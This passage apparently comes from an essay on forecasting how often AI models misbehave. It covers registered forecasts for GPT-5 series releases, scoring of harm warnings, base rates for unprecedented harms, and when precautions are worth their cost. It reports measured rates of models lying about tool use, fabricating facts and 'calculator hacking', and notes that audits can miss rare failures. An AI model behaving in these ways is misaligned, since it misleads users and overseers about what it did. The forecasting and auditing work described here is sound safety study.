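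The forecasts were informative. Simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, which persistence missed. In six of the nine categories where both were available, simulation also did better than OpenAI's older method, which extrapolates from deliberately difficult prompts.

A forecaster could probably do better by combining simulation with the previous rate. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 for GPT-5.2 to 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Increasing GPT-5.2's real rate by the same proportion gives about 31, which is closer to the observed 39 than either forecast alone. Over the nine categories with enough published data, this method has a typical error of about 1.4, compared with 1.5 for simulation and 1.6 for assuming the previous rate continues. Nobody registered the method in advance, so it needs to be tested on the next model.

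Registering the forecasts was useful because it exposed the later changes. The researchers filed their forecasts before GPT-5.4's release and revised them afterwards, but before looking at the results. While analysing the data, they found they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made persistence look worse than it was. They corrected the mistake and published results for all three versions.

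Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product, such as in how web tools behaved. OpenAI may be able to fix these. Forecasting is harder for outsiders, who can't see private conversations, so OpenAI also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Across three models, forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. If OpenAI regularly published the previous model's rates, outsiders might well get better forecasts from those than from WildChat.

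### Confirmed threats and forgotten warnings

Researchers can predict the rate of lies about tools because they already know what such a lie looks like. Evidence about new kinds of harm is usually a list, such as the threat reports in which several AI companies describe the scams, influence campaigns and hacking their investigators have confirmed. These reports can't show foresight, because companies write them after the events and include only threats that turned out to be real.

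As with flags, a reader also needs to know about the warnings that came to nothing. Suppose a report describes ten new tactics, the company can prove that it had warned of eight, and experts could have imagined 600 tactics beforehand. If the company had warned of 12 of the 600, eight hits would be extraordinary. If it had warned of 500, it would have got about eight hits by choosing at random.

Warnings without a deadline can also come true by chance. If an event has a 5% chance of happening each year, someone who predicts it every January has a 79% chance of being right at least once in 30 years.

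The remedy is to score a complete, dated list of warnings. Each entry needs a probability, a deadline and a named judge. A company can seal the sensitive entries, as it would seal its flags. Suppose three forecasters assess the same 100 possible harms, five of which happen within two years. The first gives every harm a 90% chance. The second gives each one 5%, the share of harms on earlier lists that happened. The third gives 30% to ten harms, three of which happen, and 2% to the other 90. The last column gives the logarithmic score in bits, where lower is better.

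| Forecaster | Confirmed harms given at least 30% | Total penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warns of everything | 5 of 5 | 316 |
| Uses the past rate | 0 of 5 | 29 |
| Singles out ten | 3 of 5 | 23 |

On the full list, the first forecaster does more than ten times worse than someone who knows only the past rate, but would look best in a report that listed only confirmed harms. The third forecaster shows some skill, though with only five events the difference could easily be luck.

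A forecaster can still manipulate a complete list by adding a thousand near-impossible harms at 0.1% each to improve the average score, or by entering the same harm under five names to collect five hits. Comparing the total with a reference forecast for the same entries removes most of the benefit of padding, and an outside editor could merge duplicates before the test starts. The list also needs an entry for "something not on this list", so that the score penalizes forecasters for failing to imagine what happened.

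### The base rate of something that has never happened

The reference forecast for a new harm is hard to choose. The observed rate is zero, but a forecast of zero would claim that the event is impossible. Statisticians often add a small imaginary count instead. If an event has happened K times in N periods, two common estimates of its probability in the next period are

Laplace: (K + 1) / (N + 2)

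Jeffreys: (K + ½) / (N + 1)

After 20 years without an event, Laplace's formula gives 4.5% for the next year and Jeffreys's gives 2.4%. The rule of three gives only an upper limit, about 15%. The starting date matters more than the formula. If the necessary technology has existed for only four years, the estimates become 17% and 10%. The formulas use only the number of years without an event, so they give the same answer for a new email scam as for the end of civilisation. They should therefore serve as a rough starting point when there is no better evidence.

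A category of risk may have a base rate even when each risk in it is new. Williams and colleagues know of one significant new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT across the GPT-5 series, calculator hacking, which appeared with GPT-5.1. That is one in the three releases after the original GPT-5. A forecaster could use this crude rate to estimate the chance that the next release will bring some new misbehaviour, but not to predict which kind.

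For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered the opposite forecast, that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. They assumed that their audit would detect any kind that appeared at least ten times. At a rate of 0.003%, a sample of 700,000 replies would contain about 20 cases on average, with about a 0.5% chance of fewer than ten. The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, as predicted.

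The test is well defined, but passing it is weak evidence of foresight, because "nothing new" is the persistence forecast and would also have been right for GPT-5.2. The audit's ability to notice new behaviour is also largely assumed. The evidence is that the audit would have found calculator hacking, but that was fairly common. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

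Near misses can give a better estimate if the harm has a precursor that researchers can measure. In some tests, Jones and colleagues forecast how many requests would exceed a set probability of eliciting a behaviour, even though none in the small sample did. Their forecasts were wrong by a factor of about six or seven on average, while the simpler method was wrong by a factor of 2,000 or more. But the researchers had to name the behaviour before they could measure how close the model came to it, so their method can predict the first occurrence only of a harm that somebody has already imagined.

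### Precaution without a track record

Some warnings deserve action even if the forecaster has never been proved right. Forecasters can build a track record on scams within a few years, but not on a catastrophe that has never occurred, so a government that waited for proven foresight would never prepare for the first one. Hegre and colleagues note that users of conflict forecasts want to know about unlikely escalations as well as the most likely outcome.

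The cost rule for flags applies here too. A $1 million safeguard that would prevent half the damage from a $1 billion attack is worth buying if the chance of the attack is above 1 in 500. A laboratory demonstration that the attack works might persuade a sensible person that the chance is that high, whatever the forecaster's record.

The same reasoning fails if people apply it to every warning. If 300 forecasters each demand a $1 million safeguard and the true chance of each attack is 1 in 1,000, the safeguards cost $300 million and prevent an expected $150 million of damage. Someone could also justify almost any expense by imagining a large enough disaster. Making the harm a thousand times greater lowers the probability needed to justify a safeguard to 1 in 500,000, and nobody could use a track record to tell that from 1 in 5 million. Decisions about such claims have to rest on evidence about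 how the harm would happen, such as whether the attack works in a laboratory and whether anyone has tried it.

The cost rule also means that a weak warning may justify a cheap precaution, such as extra monitoring or a rehearsed emergency plan, but not a ban on a useful product. An organisation that acts on an untested warning can set a date to review the precaution and write down beforehand what evidence would lead it to end the precaution.
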